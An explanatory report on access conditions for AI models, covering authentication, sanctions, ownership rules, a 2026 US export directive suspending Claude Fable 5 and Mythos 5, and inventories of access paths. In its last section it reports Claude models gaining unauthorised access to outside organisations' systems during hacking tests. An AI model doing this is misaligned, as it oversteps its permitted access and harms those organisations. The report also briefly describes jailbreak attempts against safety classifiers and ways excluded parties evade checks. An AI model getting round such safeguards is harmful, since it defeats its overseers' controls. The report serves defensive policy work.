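# Access conditions on AI models: keeping prohibited parties from restricted capabilities

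## What access conditions are and whom they keep out

An access condition is a rule about who may use an AI model, or one of its capabilities, and under what circumstances. Developers can set such rules for their most capable models because they keep those models on servers that they or a partner cloud company control. Customers use a model without holding a copy of it, by sending requests over the internet to an endpoint (the network address where a deployed model accepts requests and returns answers). Whoever runs the endpoint can refuse a request. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) gives up this control, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines.

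A prohibited party is a person or organisation that an access condition excludes, either by law or by the provider's terms. A condition can cover a whole model or only a restricted capability, which is something the model can do that the provider offers only to some users, such as advanced cyber work. Limits on who may use a model come from sanctions law, export controls and the provider's own terms, not from the best-known thresholds in AI regulation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the compute-based regimes of the European Union, the United States (since revoked) and the United Kingdom. All three attach duties to the amount of computation used to train a model, and none attaches a duty to running it afterwards.

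### One model on two sets of terms

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies access to Claude Mythos Preview under a programme named Project Glasswing. It didn't release the model to the public because the model was skilled at finding weaknesses in software. On 9 June it launched two successors, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model and charged the same price for both. They differ in their safeguards and in who may use them.

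Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request as related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, or to distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and admitted that they would flag some harmless work. In its early data, more than 95% of sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8.

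Mythos 5 came with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give a small number of biology researchers access with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. These permissions cover specific capabilities, so a biologist whom Anthropic trusts with virology gets no extra help with hacking.

The arrangement has lasted, apart from an interruption in June 2026 when a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both models for all customers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, Fable is still the version for all users, and organisations apply for Mythos through verification programmes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that business customers outside the cyber programme can also use Mythos 5.2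 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. Customers can therefore get access to the restricted model in at least two ways, under different conditions.

It is harder to say how much capability those access conditions restrict. On Anthropic's own test of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. By that measure, Mythos, the restricted model, has a fairly small lead over Opus, and the safeguards on Opus matter nearly as much as the access conditions on Mythos.

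### The journey of a request

Suppose an engineer at a software firm wants Fable 5 to review some code. The first check is identity proofing, which happens when the firm opens an account. The provider establishes, usually once, that the customer is the real person or organisation they claim to be. It may ask for little more than an email address and a payment card, or for company records and identity documents. It then issues a credential, commonly a long secret string known as an API key, which the firm's software attaches to every request.

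When the request reaches the endpoint, the endpoint authenticates it by checking that it comes from the holder of a known credential. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes this kind of protection as a wall with a door and a guard, who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses. A stolen key produces the same match, so authentication doesn't show that the key is in the right hands. The paper uses the word "principal" for the entity to which a system grants permission and which it can hold accountable, and it allows several individuals to share one principal. A company's API key often works this way, so the provider can tell which company sent a request but not which engineer.

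The next step is authorisation, which determines what an authenticated user may do. The endpoint checks whether the account may use the requested model, and how much. In June 2026, it would have refused a request for Mythos 5 from a firm outside Glasswing. A request for Fable 5 goes on to the classifiers, which scan its text, and then to either Fable 5 or the fallback model. The response returns along the same route.

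Monitoring means examining records of a model's use, by software or by staff, for signs of misuse. Some signs, such as an attack spread over many requests, are not visible in any single request. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar strength, Anthropic requires that all traffic be kept for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms, and it has promised to use the data only for safety. A provider that finds misuse can respond with revocation, which means withdrawing access by disabling the key or closing the account.

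Saltzer and Schroeder had already noticed a problem with revocation: a file's owner may withdraw permission while somebody is using the file. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the contents are sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may seriously damage legitimate work. An AI provider faces the same choice if it revokes a customer's access when an agent is several hours into a task for that customer.

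Many requests reach a model less directly than the engineer's. *LLMoxie* (2026) describes a system for scientific software development in which researchers use an intermediate server, or gateway, to reach models on three commercial clouds and on an institution's own computers. The gateway authenticates and authorises users and caps requests and tokens (the word fragments that models process) per minute. With this set-up, the institution may be the only party that knows which researcher asked for what. An access path is any route by which a person or program can get a model to answer, and different parties may run the checks on different paths.

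### Who may ask, and what the model will answer

An access condition depends on who is asking, while refusals and content filters depend on what is asked, though all three are often called "safeguards". Training gives a model a tendency to refuse certain requests. A content filter, such as Fable's classifiers, sits outside the model and blocks or diverts requests on certain subjects. Under an access condition, a person under sanctions may be barred from using Fable 5 even for a soup recipe, while a Glasswing partner may ask Mythos 5 questions about software exploits that Fable would hand to a weaker model.

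Filters and access conditions also fail in different ways. A filter fails when someone words a request so that the classifier misses it. Anthropic has fairly strong evidence that this is hard to do with Fable 5. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards across the board) in over 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial session. Anthropic thinks it probably cannot prevent universal jailbreaks altogether, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Getting past an access condition takes no skill with words. It fails when a prohibited party holds a valid credential, or when a request arrives by a route that nobody checks.

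Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing models in use and concluded that fine-tuning (further training of a model) removes the enforcement mechanisms inside the model, whereas controls on the platform around it can persist. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement; a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. This conclusion, however, follows from where the controls are, because retraining a model does not change the list of accounts that may access it.

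Access conditions and filters make up for each other's weaknesses. Anthropic could open Fable 5 to the public, about whom it knows little, because the filters were broad, and it could lift filters for Glasswing partners because it knew who they were. Either can also change without the other. Fable stayed open to the same general public between versions 5.1 and 5.2, but Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with 5.2 and says the safeguards are as robust as before.

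### The prohibited parties

Access conditions for advanced models exclude several kinds of people and organisations, and the provider needs a different fact to recognise each of them.

| Prohibited party | Ground for exclusion | What the provider has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| People in unsupported places | The provider does not offer the model there, by choice or because of the law | Where the user really is |
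| Firms owned from those places | The owner could use the model through a company registered elsewhere | Who controls the customer, through any holding companies |
| Sanctioned persons | The law forbids dealings with them | The customer's true name, and whether a government list contains it |
| Banned users | Earlier misuse | Whether a new account belongs to an old customer |
| Competitors who distil | The provider's terms forbid training rival models on its outputs | What the customer does with the answers |
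| Insiders without permission for a given use | Their job gives them access for some purposes only | What this request is for |

A provider can try to establish a customer's location, ownership and legal name before it answers any requests, but distillation depends on what the customer does with the model. Each request may look ordinary, and the customer may have passed every check at sign-up. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to extract Claude's capabilities to train competing models in authoritarian countries, and it worries that such models could be released without adequate safeguards. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar problem in 1975, in which a taxpayer lets an adviser see details of his income but wants to stop the adviser from passing them to a firm that compiles mailing lists. Control over information after its release was the most demanding kind of protection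 they considered, and they found that systems offering it were rare and incomplete.

Insiders are perhaps the easiest of these parties to overlook. An insider may be an employee of the developer, a contractor who tests models, or an employee of an approved customer who uses the company's access for a private project. All of them hold valid credentials. A condition that only limits access to approved organisations does not exclude them, because their organisation has approval, so the condition also has to specify the permitted uses.

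One party can also belong in several rows. For example, a laboratory in an unsupported country might buy access through a foreign subsidiary and distil the answers. The party to be kept out may also be someone other than the person typing. Ansari distinguishes four roles an adversary can have: the developer of the model, the company that deploys it, the end user, and whoever fine-tunes it or builds software around it. A deploying company that resells access may run the checks itself and could misreport what it does. None of Ansari's twenty mechanisms was rated adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

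### Two principles from computer security

The problem of one machine serving many people with different permissions is older than AI. By the early 1970s, organisations were sharing computers because the machines were expensive, and researchers had to work out how to give each user access to only some of the contents. Two of their conclusions apply to AI models almost unchanged.

Saltzer and Schroeder defined complete mediation as the principle that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to include start-up, recovery after a fault, shutdown and maintenance, when engineers are tempted to switch checks off. The principle requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request. It also calls for caution about reusing the result of an earlier check. If an endpoint saves time by treating a key as valid for an hour after checking it, a customer whom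 the provider bans five minutes after the check can keep using the model until the hour is up.

A missing access check can go unnoticed for a long time because ordinary users do not try to use what they are not allowed to use. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore advised designers to deny access by default and list who is allowed in, rather than grant it by default and list who is kept out. An error in a list of permitted users tends to shut out a legitimate user, who complains, while an error in a list of excluded users lets in someone who does not report it. Mythos 5 follows their advice, since nobody has access without approval. Fable 5 is open to the public except for those whom Anthropic excludes, and the mistakes that matter in any service of that kind are likely to go unreported.

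Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share computers but feared a malicious user with a legitimate account. The study proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a user's program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. Nobody must be able to tamper with the monitor, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it works.

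Anderson used a Honeywell computer of the time to show what these requirements rule out. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which was a reference monitor of a sort. But programs called on the operating system for tasks such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

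The same test is useful for an AI provider. The code that looks up a key and a list of permitted models can be short enough for engineers to examine line by line. A classifier that judges the meaning of a request is a large neural network that nobody can verify this way, so the evidence for Fable's classifiers comes from hours of attempted attacks. Anderson's rule on exceptions also applies, so any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. This would include an internal research tool that reaches the model without passing the endpoint's check, even if few people use it.

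Anderson stated explicitly that the reference monitor presupposes positive identification of every user at all times, physical security, and protected communications, all of which he left to other measures. Even a flawless check at the endpoint will still admit a prohibited party that obtained its account under a false name.

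## Writing a condition that can be checked

A rule such as "no access for foreign nationals" restricts people, but an endpoint has to apply it to requests. Each request includes a credential, a network address and some text, and the credential is linked to an account record containing whatever the provider collected at sign-up. Before the endpoint can apply the rule, someone has to restate it as a condition that can be checked against this information.

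To apply the instruction "keep out companies from unsupported countries", the provider first has to decide what makes a company "from" a country. It could be the place of registration, the head office, the owners or the place where the staff work, and each choice excludes a different set of companies. Next, the provider picks a record that will count as evidence, such as an extract from a company register, and sets a threshold, such as the ownership share that disqualifies a company. A program can then compare the account file with the rule. The company may pass or fail, or its status may be unknown because the record is missing or out of date.

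Most access conditions rest on one or more of five facts about the user.

| Fact | What the provider can observe | Why the evidence is weak | How fast it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The network address of a request, the app store's country | The address shows where traffic joins the internet, which may be far from the user | Within hours, when someone travels |
| Residence | Billing address, country of the payment card | People keep bank accounts in countries they have left | When someone moves house |
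| Nationality | A passport or identity card | One document shows one nationality, and a company's key hides who is typing | Rarely for a person, but a shared key can change hands at any moment |
| Company ownership | Company registers, the customer's own declaration | Registers may name only the nearest holding company | With any sale of shares |
| Purpose | The customer's explanation, the content of requests | An explanation costs nothing to invent, and the same request can serve many ends | With the next request |

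### Location and residence

According to its support pages, Anthropic limits Claude.ai to customers who are physically in a supported region, and the Claude app may be missing from app stores elsewhere. Anthropic also tells paying customers to give a billing address that matches the country of their payment method. A network address is evidence of where someone is now, while a payment card is better evidence of where they live. If a French engineer spends a week in Moscow, her card still points to France, but a rule about physical presence excludes her until she leaves. The same rule admits a Muscovite on holiday in Paris, even though his card points to Russia. A provider that writes only "users from Russia" hasn't decided whether either person is excluded.

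Even a precise rule about location can be checked only if the evidence shows which side of the boundary a user is on. Anthropic's list of supported countries includes Ukraine, except for Crimea and the Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions. According to izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні*, the exceptions follow the regions' administrative borders, regardless of who controls each part. The city of Zaporizhzhia is under Ukrainian control, yet users there lost access through both mobile and fixed-line internet providers. Residents of Kherson reported that they could not buy or activate a paid subscription. The outlet adds that Western technology companies often apply sanctions this way, and that Zoom and Electronic Arts had earlier restricted their services in the same two cities.

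The rule was presumably meant to target the occupied territory. But the front line moves, and a network address can't reliably show which side of it someone is on, so an administrative border is much easier to apply. Using that border also shuts out people in unoccupied parts of the five regions, whom there was no reason to exclude. The rule also covers companies registered or headquartered in the five regions, even if their employees work in other parts of Ukraine or abroad.

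### Nationality and the order of 12 June 2026

Few online services have any record of their users' nationality, which makes it a difficult basis for a condition even though it seldom changes. Anthropic began to introduce identity screening only in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), and it asks for a government document only in some cases. Two months later, the US government imposed a condition that depended entirely on nationality.

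At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day and left its other models running.

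The only reason Anthropic gave was "to ensure compliance". It never said that it was unable to check nationality, but a narrower response would have been difficult. By its own account, it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, and it had asked only some of its users for identity documents. It also knew which organisations had access to Mythos, about 200 in all, but an organisation's name does not show the nationality of the employees using the model.

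The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that such an order can cover indirect use. A sales platform or coding tool may send requests to a model automatically, and a foreign employee or contractor may use the tool without knowing which model it relies on. To separate users by nationality, Anthropic would have needed information from its customers, many of whom would have had to collect it first. For most requests, Anthropic therefore did not know whether the user was a foreign national, and the order left no time to find out.

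The term "any foreign national" also needed a definition. Read literally, it includes permanent residents, whom American export rules ordinarily treat like citizens. Whether the condition covered an engineer with a green card therefore depended on which reading the government intended.

The government cited national security. Officials feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a particular jailbreak. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports a broader worry in the administration that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse advanced models.

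Anthropic objected to the evidence and the procedure. It had received only a verbal account of a narrow jailbreak, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. It reviewed a demonstration in which the technique had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were equally capable. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

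Anthropic's claim about the vulnerabilities is its own assessment, and the government published no evidence to compare it with. Whoever was right about the jailbreak, the order was flawed because it responded to a concern about a filter with a condition on nationality. An American could have used the same jailbreak, and a foreign intelligence service could have worked through an American company. The order also shut out Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom might have helped repair the safeguards. Nationality was a poor proxy for working for a hostile government, and one that Anthropic had little means of observing.

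The first relaxation replaced the original condition with a fact that Anthropic could look up. On Friday 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. Anthropic began restoring access for the "approved set", which it described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. An endpoint can apply such a list by checking whether an organisation's account is on it. Oddly, Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for the public. That order makes sense if the government distrusted the filters and was willing to rely on knowing the users.

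On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Sobhan, Lutnick's letter tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic also promised new classifiers for harmful cyber requests and pre-release access for government evaluators. For some weeks, the new classifiers would also send some routine coding and debugging work to the older Opus 4.8. The government thus got changes to the filters it had originally complained about, and none of the commitments Sobhan lists involved checking anyone's nationality.

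The department kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fails to meet its commitments or if "circumstances change". Customers can't evaluate the second condition for themselves, so a hospital or bank that builds on Fable can't tell in advance which events would end its access to the model.

### Ownership

Anthropic had already written a more detailed condition for companies. In September 2025 it observed that firms from unsupported regions, where it does not permit its products, continued to use its services, for example through subsidiaries registered in other countries. A rule based on the customer's own address would not cover those subsidiaries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to organisations whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. The ban includes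 any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions.

Anthropic's stated concerns were that laws in such companies' home countries can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that the companies could use Claude to build products for a rival military or to train competing models by distillation. Anthropic can't observe a future demand from an intelligence service, so it uses ownership as a proxy for exposure to one. The June order used nationality as a similar proxy, but for ownership there are usually documents to consult. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* notes that large groups such as ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be affected, and that the ban covers organisations that reach the models through cloud platforms as well as direct customers.

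When ownership passes through several companies, the result of applying the 50% threshold can depend on how the provider counts indirect shares. Suppose that a firm in an unsupported region owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software company in Germany. If the provider multiplies the shares along the chain, the firm holds 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the German company, so the German company passes. If the provider checks who controls each link instead, the German company fails, because the firm controls the holding company and the holding company controls the German one. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a method for indirect shares, but its broader wording about control would exclude the German company either way.

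That broader wording covers cases the numeric threshold misses, but it is harder to apply. A shareholder with 40% may control a company if the other shares are spread among many holders, or if a contract lets that shareholder appoint the directors. No register records control as a single figure, so a person has to read documents and make a judgement. An ownership rule like this works best if a program first rejects the clear cases by number and staff then examine the companies near the threshold.

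The revised regional policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 kept the same approach. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, presents most of that autumn's changes as clarifications of existing rules, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) confirms that Anthropic described the regional change the same way. The policy excludes an organisation if it is registered or headquartered in an unsupported region, or if people or organisations there control it or own a majority of it. The September 2025 announcement had applied its 50% figure only to shares held by companies. Including individual owners matters for a firm owned by one person, with no parent company.

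Anthropic's policy treats any country or region it doesn't list as unsupported, according to 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026), which relies on the Russian agency RIA Novosti. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this approach, denial by default. The policy covers the consumer apps, the API, partner clouds and resellers.

The rule also applies to all employees of an excluded organisation, wherever they are, but there is little evidence to identify them. A Moscow company's registration papers show what it is when it opens an account. But if one of its programmers opens a personal account in Lisbon and pays with a Portuguese card, location and residence both look acceptable, and nothing in an ordinary request identifies the employer. Anthropic has grounds to close the account if it learns who employs the programmer, but it has no dependable way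 to find out.

Nationality plays a much smaller part than it did in the June order. the-geek.ru's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* explains that a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company remains eligible. Press accounts of the policy differ on owners. EconoTimes refers to people in an unsupported region, while 72news.ru refers to citizens of unsupported states. A Berlin design studio owned by a Russian citizen who has lived there for twenty years would pass a test based on the owner's residence but fail one based on citizenship. Staff who check such a customer need to know which fact to ask for.

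Evidence of ownership can also go out of date without any sign in the traffic, because a company can be sold while its engineers keep sending the same kinds of request with the same key. If a provider rechecks owners once a year, and a sale is equally likely on any day, a company that becomes prohibited through a sale will keep its access for six months on average. Quarterly checks would cut the average to about six weeks, but would take four times as much staff time and inconvenience customers four times as often. Requiring customers to report changes of control helps with the honest ones. For the others, a provider can watch public news of acquisitions, which will reveal the larger deals.

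### Purpose

Conditions on purpose come closest to what providers worry about, but the evidence that someone meets them is the weakest. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) that took effect on 12 November covers how people use its products and does not ban any industry as such. It permits a weapons manufacturer to draft its holiday rota with Claude, but prohibits running a network of fake accounts, even for a charity.

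At sign-up, the provider has only the customer's word about how the model will be used. Later requests are better evidence but still ambiguous, because a request to find flaws in a web server reads the same whether the sender maintains the server or intends to attack it. A provider can make a condition easier to check by basing it on something that leaves a record instead of on the user's purpose. For example, it can replace "for defensive work only" with "only against systems that the customer has shown it controls", and software can then compare the target of each request with a list of those systems. The narrower condition will also block some honest work, such as research on widely used software that belongs to somebody else.

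Checking a purpose condition only at sign-up also isn't enough, because a user's purpose may change and someone else may start using the account. Anthropic may respond to a suspected violation with a warning, limits on the rate or amount of use, suspension or termination. This range suits purpose conditions because, unlike a country's presence on a list, evidence of purpose builds up gradually. A provider's suspicion can be slight after one request and strong after fifty.

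### When another company sees the user

Providers often sell to businesses that have their own users, and the provider may then see none of the five facts about the person asking. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* let the customer and its users use the service only in compliance with the regional policy and the Usage Policy. The customer is better placed than the provider to know who its users are, but it also earns money from them.

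OpenAI and Google likewise publish lists of countries where developers may use their models. EconoTimes reports that from 20 November 2026, OpenAI reviews outside services that connect users directly to its models, including gateways and model routers (services that pass each request to one of several models). These partners must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and look into suspected violations. Anthropic's regional policy restricts access based on who owns the customer, while OpenAI's review assesses whether the company that can see the users is fit to check them. A developer could sensibly adopt both. Google develops its own models and also offers Claude on its cloud, where Anthropic's regional policy still applies.

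### What the law requires

Many of these exclusions go further than any statute requires, and a provider could drop them by rewriting its terms, but it must still comply with export controls and sanctions.

American export controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country. They also apply when a foreign national receives controlled technology inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". According to Greenberg Traurig, the June order was the first known use of these powers to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The Biden administration had earlier tried to control weights instead of access. Its January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

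The order has not restricted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 since 30 June 2026, but it showed that such a duty can arrive late on a Friday afternoon and take effect at once. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify every tool that can call a frontier model, find out whether foreign employees or contractors can use it, and keep records of when they suspended access and what they used instead. A company that has already identified these tools and their users can comply with a nationality condition by switching off a few tools, while one that hasn't may have to switch off everything, as Anthropic did.

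Sanctions are an older and more settled form of access condition. American companies may not provide services to people and organisations that the Treasury has blocked and whose names it publishes. The prohibition extends to any company in which blocked persons together own 50% or more, even if the company isn't on the list. A provider that only compares customers' names with the list can therefore miss companies it may not serve.

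The Treasury's rule covers companies that blocked parties own 50% or more of, while the threshold in Anthropic's 2025 announcement is "more than 50%". The law therefore forbids serving an equal joint venture between a blocked company and one that isn't blocked, but Anthropic's threshold alone would not exclude it. Anthropic's commercial terms separately require both sides to obey the law, so the venture is still prohibited, but software that checks only for shares above 50% would miss it. The Treasury's rule also adds up the holdings of several blocked owners, so a provider that looks for one majority shareholder would fail to exclude a company in which one blocked person owns 30% and another 25%.

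In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who train large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The proposal rested on presidential orders from 2021 and 2023, and President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. By the middle of that year the department had not issued a final rule, so the requirements were not binding. The rule would also have applied to companies that rent out computing power, which makes it an awkward fit for a developer that sells answers from its own model.

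Governments also apply a good deal of informal pressure, which falls between law and contract. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary framework under which developers can offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. That month, after a request from the administration, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. For customers outside that group, the request had much the same effect as an order. But a condition set this way is harder to check, because a request need not come with published criteria.

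### Four questions to ask of any condition

A drafter can test an access condition by asking who checks it, what they observe, when someone rechecks it, and what happens when nobody knows whether the condition is met.

The order of 12 June fails on the first question because it named a fact that Anthropic had not recorded for most users, which left the remaining questions without good answers. The list of 26 June does well on the first two, because Anthropic could look up an organisation's account itself. The ban on employees of excluded companies has a problem with the second question, because the employer knows who works there and Anthropic usually doesn't. Anthropic's regional checks at least partly answer the third, since a connection from an unsupported area can trigger a new identity check.

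An ownership condition that meets the test might read as follows. An organisation may use the restricted model only while its file contains a register extract and a signed declaration of ownership, each no more than twelve months old. The provider's compliance staff, not the sales team, compare the two documents and trace any owner with a share above 10%. They repeat the check every year, and within five working days of any report that the company has changed hands. If a document is missing or has expired, the organisation can use only the public model until the staff have reviewed a replacement. The numbers are matters of judgement, but an outsider could use this condition and a sample of files to check whether the provider was following it.

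The last of the four questions deserves the most thought, because prohibited parties have some influence over whether a check can settle their status. Suppose a service has a million customers, of whom 1,000 are prohibited, and its check settles the status of 95% of customers, leaving 50,000 unknown. If the prohibited parties are spread evenly, only 50 of them are in the unknown group, and admitting the whole group does little harm. But a party that expects to fail the check will try to keep its status unknown, for instance by registering in a place where company records are closed to the public. In the worst case, all 1,000 are in the unknown group, and a provider that admits unknown customers would admit every prohibited party, even though its check is always right when it gives an answer.

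Refusing all 50,000 would solve this but shut out at least 49,000 legitimate customers. Refusal does little harm for a model like Mythos, which only about 200 invited organisations could use in June 2026. For a public service, the harm is serious enough that a reduced service may be better. Fable 5 already passes flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, and a provider could do the same for customers of unknown status until they produce the missing document.

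## Listing every path to the model

Even a well-drafted condition works only where somebody applies it. Suppose a provider checks who owns each company that signs up on its website, but a cloud partner that sells the same model asks only for a payment card. An excluded company can open an account with the partner instead. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access, and a provider can't know whether it meets that standard until it has listed every access path to its model.

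### Where to look

An access path runs from a person or program to a copy of the model's weights, so the provider can search from both ends. Engineers start from the weights and list every machine that holds a working copy, including those in partners' data centres, and every endpoint that passes requests to each copy. Legal, finance and personnel staff start from the people and go through contracts, invoices and permissions to find everyone the company has allowed to use the model. The two lists should match. A contract with no endpoint may just be an old deal that never went ahead, but if an endpoint matches no contract or team, somebody may have set it up and forgotten it.

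Usage figures provide another check. Model servers normally count the tokens they process. If their total is larger than the total in the monitoring records, some requests are probably arriving by a path that nobody monitors.

A list based on what staff believe to be true is likely to have gaps. Anthropic had this problem in 2026, when it was looking for paths from its models to the internet. During tests of their hacking ability, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems online. To find all such cases, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates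 AI models, and they included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further case as serious.

Those paths led out of the model, while an access inventory covers the paths into it, but the same mistake is easy to make with both. Anthropic made the mistake of starting its search where it expected a problem. Its second search covered far more material and narrowed it down later, which is also the better order for an inventory.

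### From public apps to staff tools

The developer's own apps and API are the easiest paths to list, since the developer signs up the customers, runs the endpoint and keeps the records. On a cloud platform, the cloud company opens the account and checks the credential, and the customer may never deal with the developer. An authorised reseller adds another company between the customer and the developer.

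Customers also build models into their own products, such as helpdesks and coding tools, whose users reach the model through the customer's key. A provider can't list all of these users, but it can list each customer whose product passes on outsiders' requests and record what that customer has agreed to check.

The other paths serve the people who develop and test the model. In a contractor environment, outside workers use the model on the developer's behalf, often on computers the contractor runs. Engineers open test endpoints to try a model before release, and employees use models in their daily work. These paths are easy to leave off the list because they carry little traffic and don't appear in sales records, yet they may lead to the most capable models with the fewest safeguards. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, the models ran without their cyber safeguards, as is standard in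 such tests, and the same outside partner had built all the test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third-party environment. Anyone who could send requests to a model in such a test environment would get capabilities that the public product withholds.

### What to record about each path

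For every path on the list, the provider should record who authenticates the user, who can read the traffic, and who can revoke access and how quickly. On its own API, the provider does all of this itself. On other paths, different companies may do these things, or nobody may.

Often only the company that authenticates a user knows who that user is, as when a bank's employees share one key. Strangers can also use a key if it is stolen or if a gateway that uses it is exposed.

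The entry for reading traffic should distinguish those who can read it from those who do. A contractor may store every request for a year without anyone reading them. How much a reader sees also matters, since some attacks are visible only across many requests.

The power to revoke access can also be split between the provider and its customer. In June 2026, heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reported that JPMorgan Chase had cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models, as Goldman Sachs had done earlier, reportedly because of Anthropic's terms of use. Each bank knew which employees worked in Hong Kong and could revoke their access without affecting colleagues in New York. A provider that sees only a bank's key would have to cut off the whole bank or rely on network addresses to identify the Hong Kong staff.

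Access can change faster on some paths than on others, even when a single company makes the decision. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, Anthropic promised it first on its own services, including the Claude Platform and Claude.ai (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Customers of the large cloud companies were to get it "as quickly as possible", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The delay in switching the model on may have had causes that don't apply to switching one off, so a provider that wants to know how long revocation takes should time it on each path with a dummy account.

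### How a path becomes unmonitored

An access path is unmonitored when nobody who can act on misuse sees enough of the traffic to recognise it. A path with complete records can still be unmonitored if the people who hold them don't know what misuse looks like or have no power to stop it.

This happens easily when two companies split the responsibility. A cloud company may know each customer's name and store the text of the requests, but leave the text unread because it belongs to the customer. The developer knows what distillation looks like, but may receive only a monthly usage total. Each company can reasonably assume that the other is monitoring. Relays make the problem worse because they forward many people's requests through pooled accounts, so even a company that reads the traffic can't tell how many people sent it. The remedy is a contract that names the company responsible for monitoring,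 gives it the data it needs, and requires the other to act on its warnings within a fixed time.

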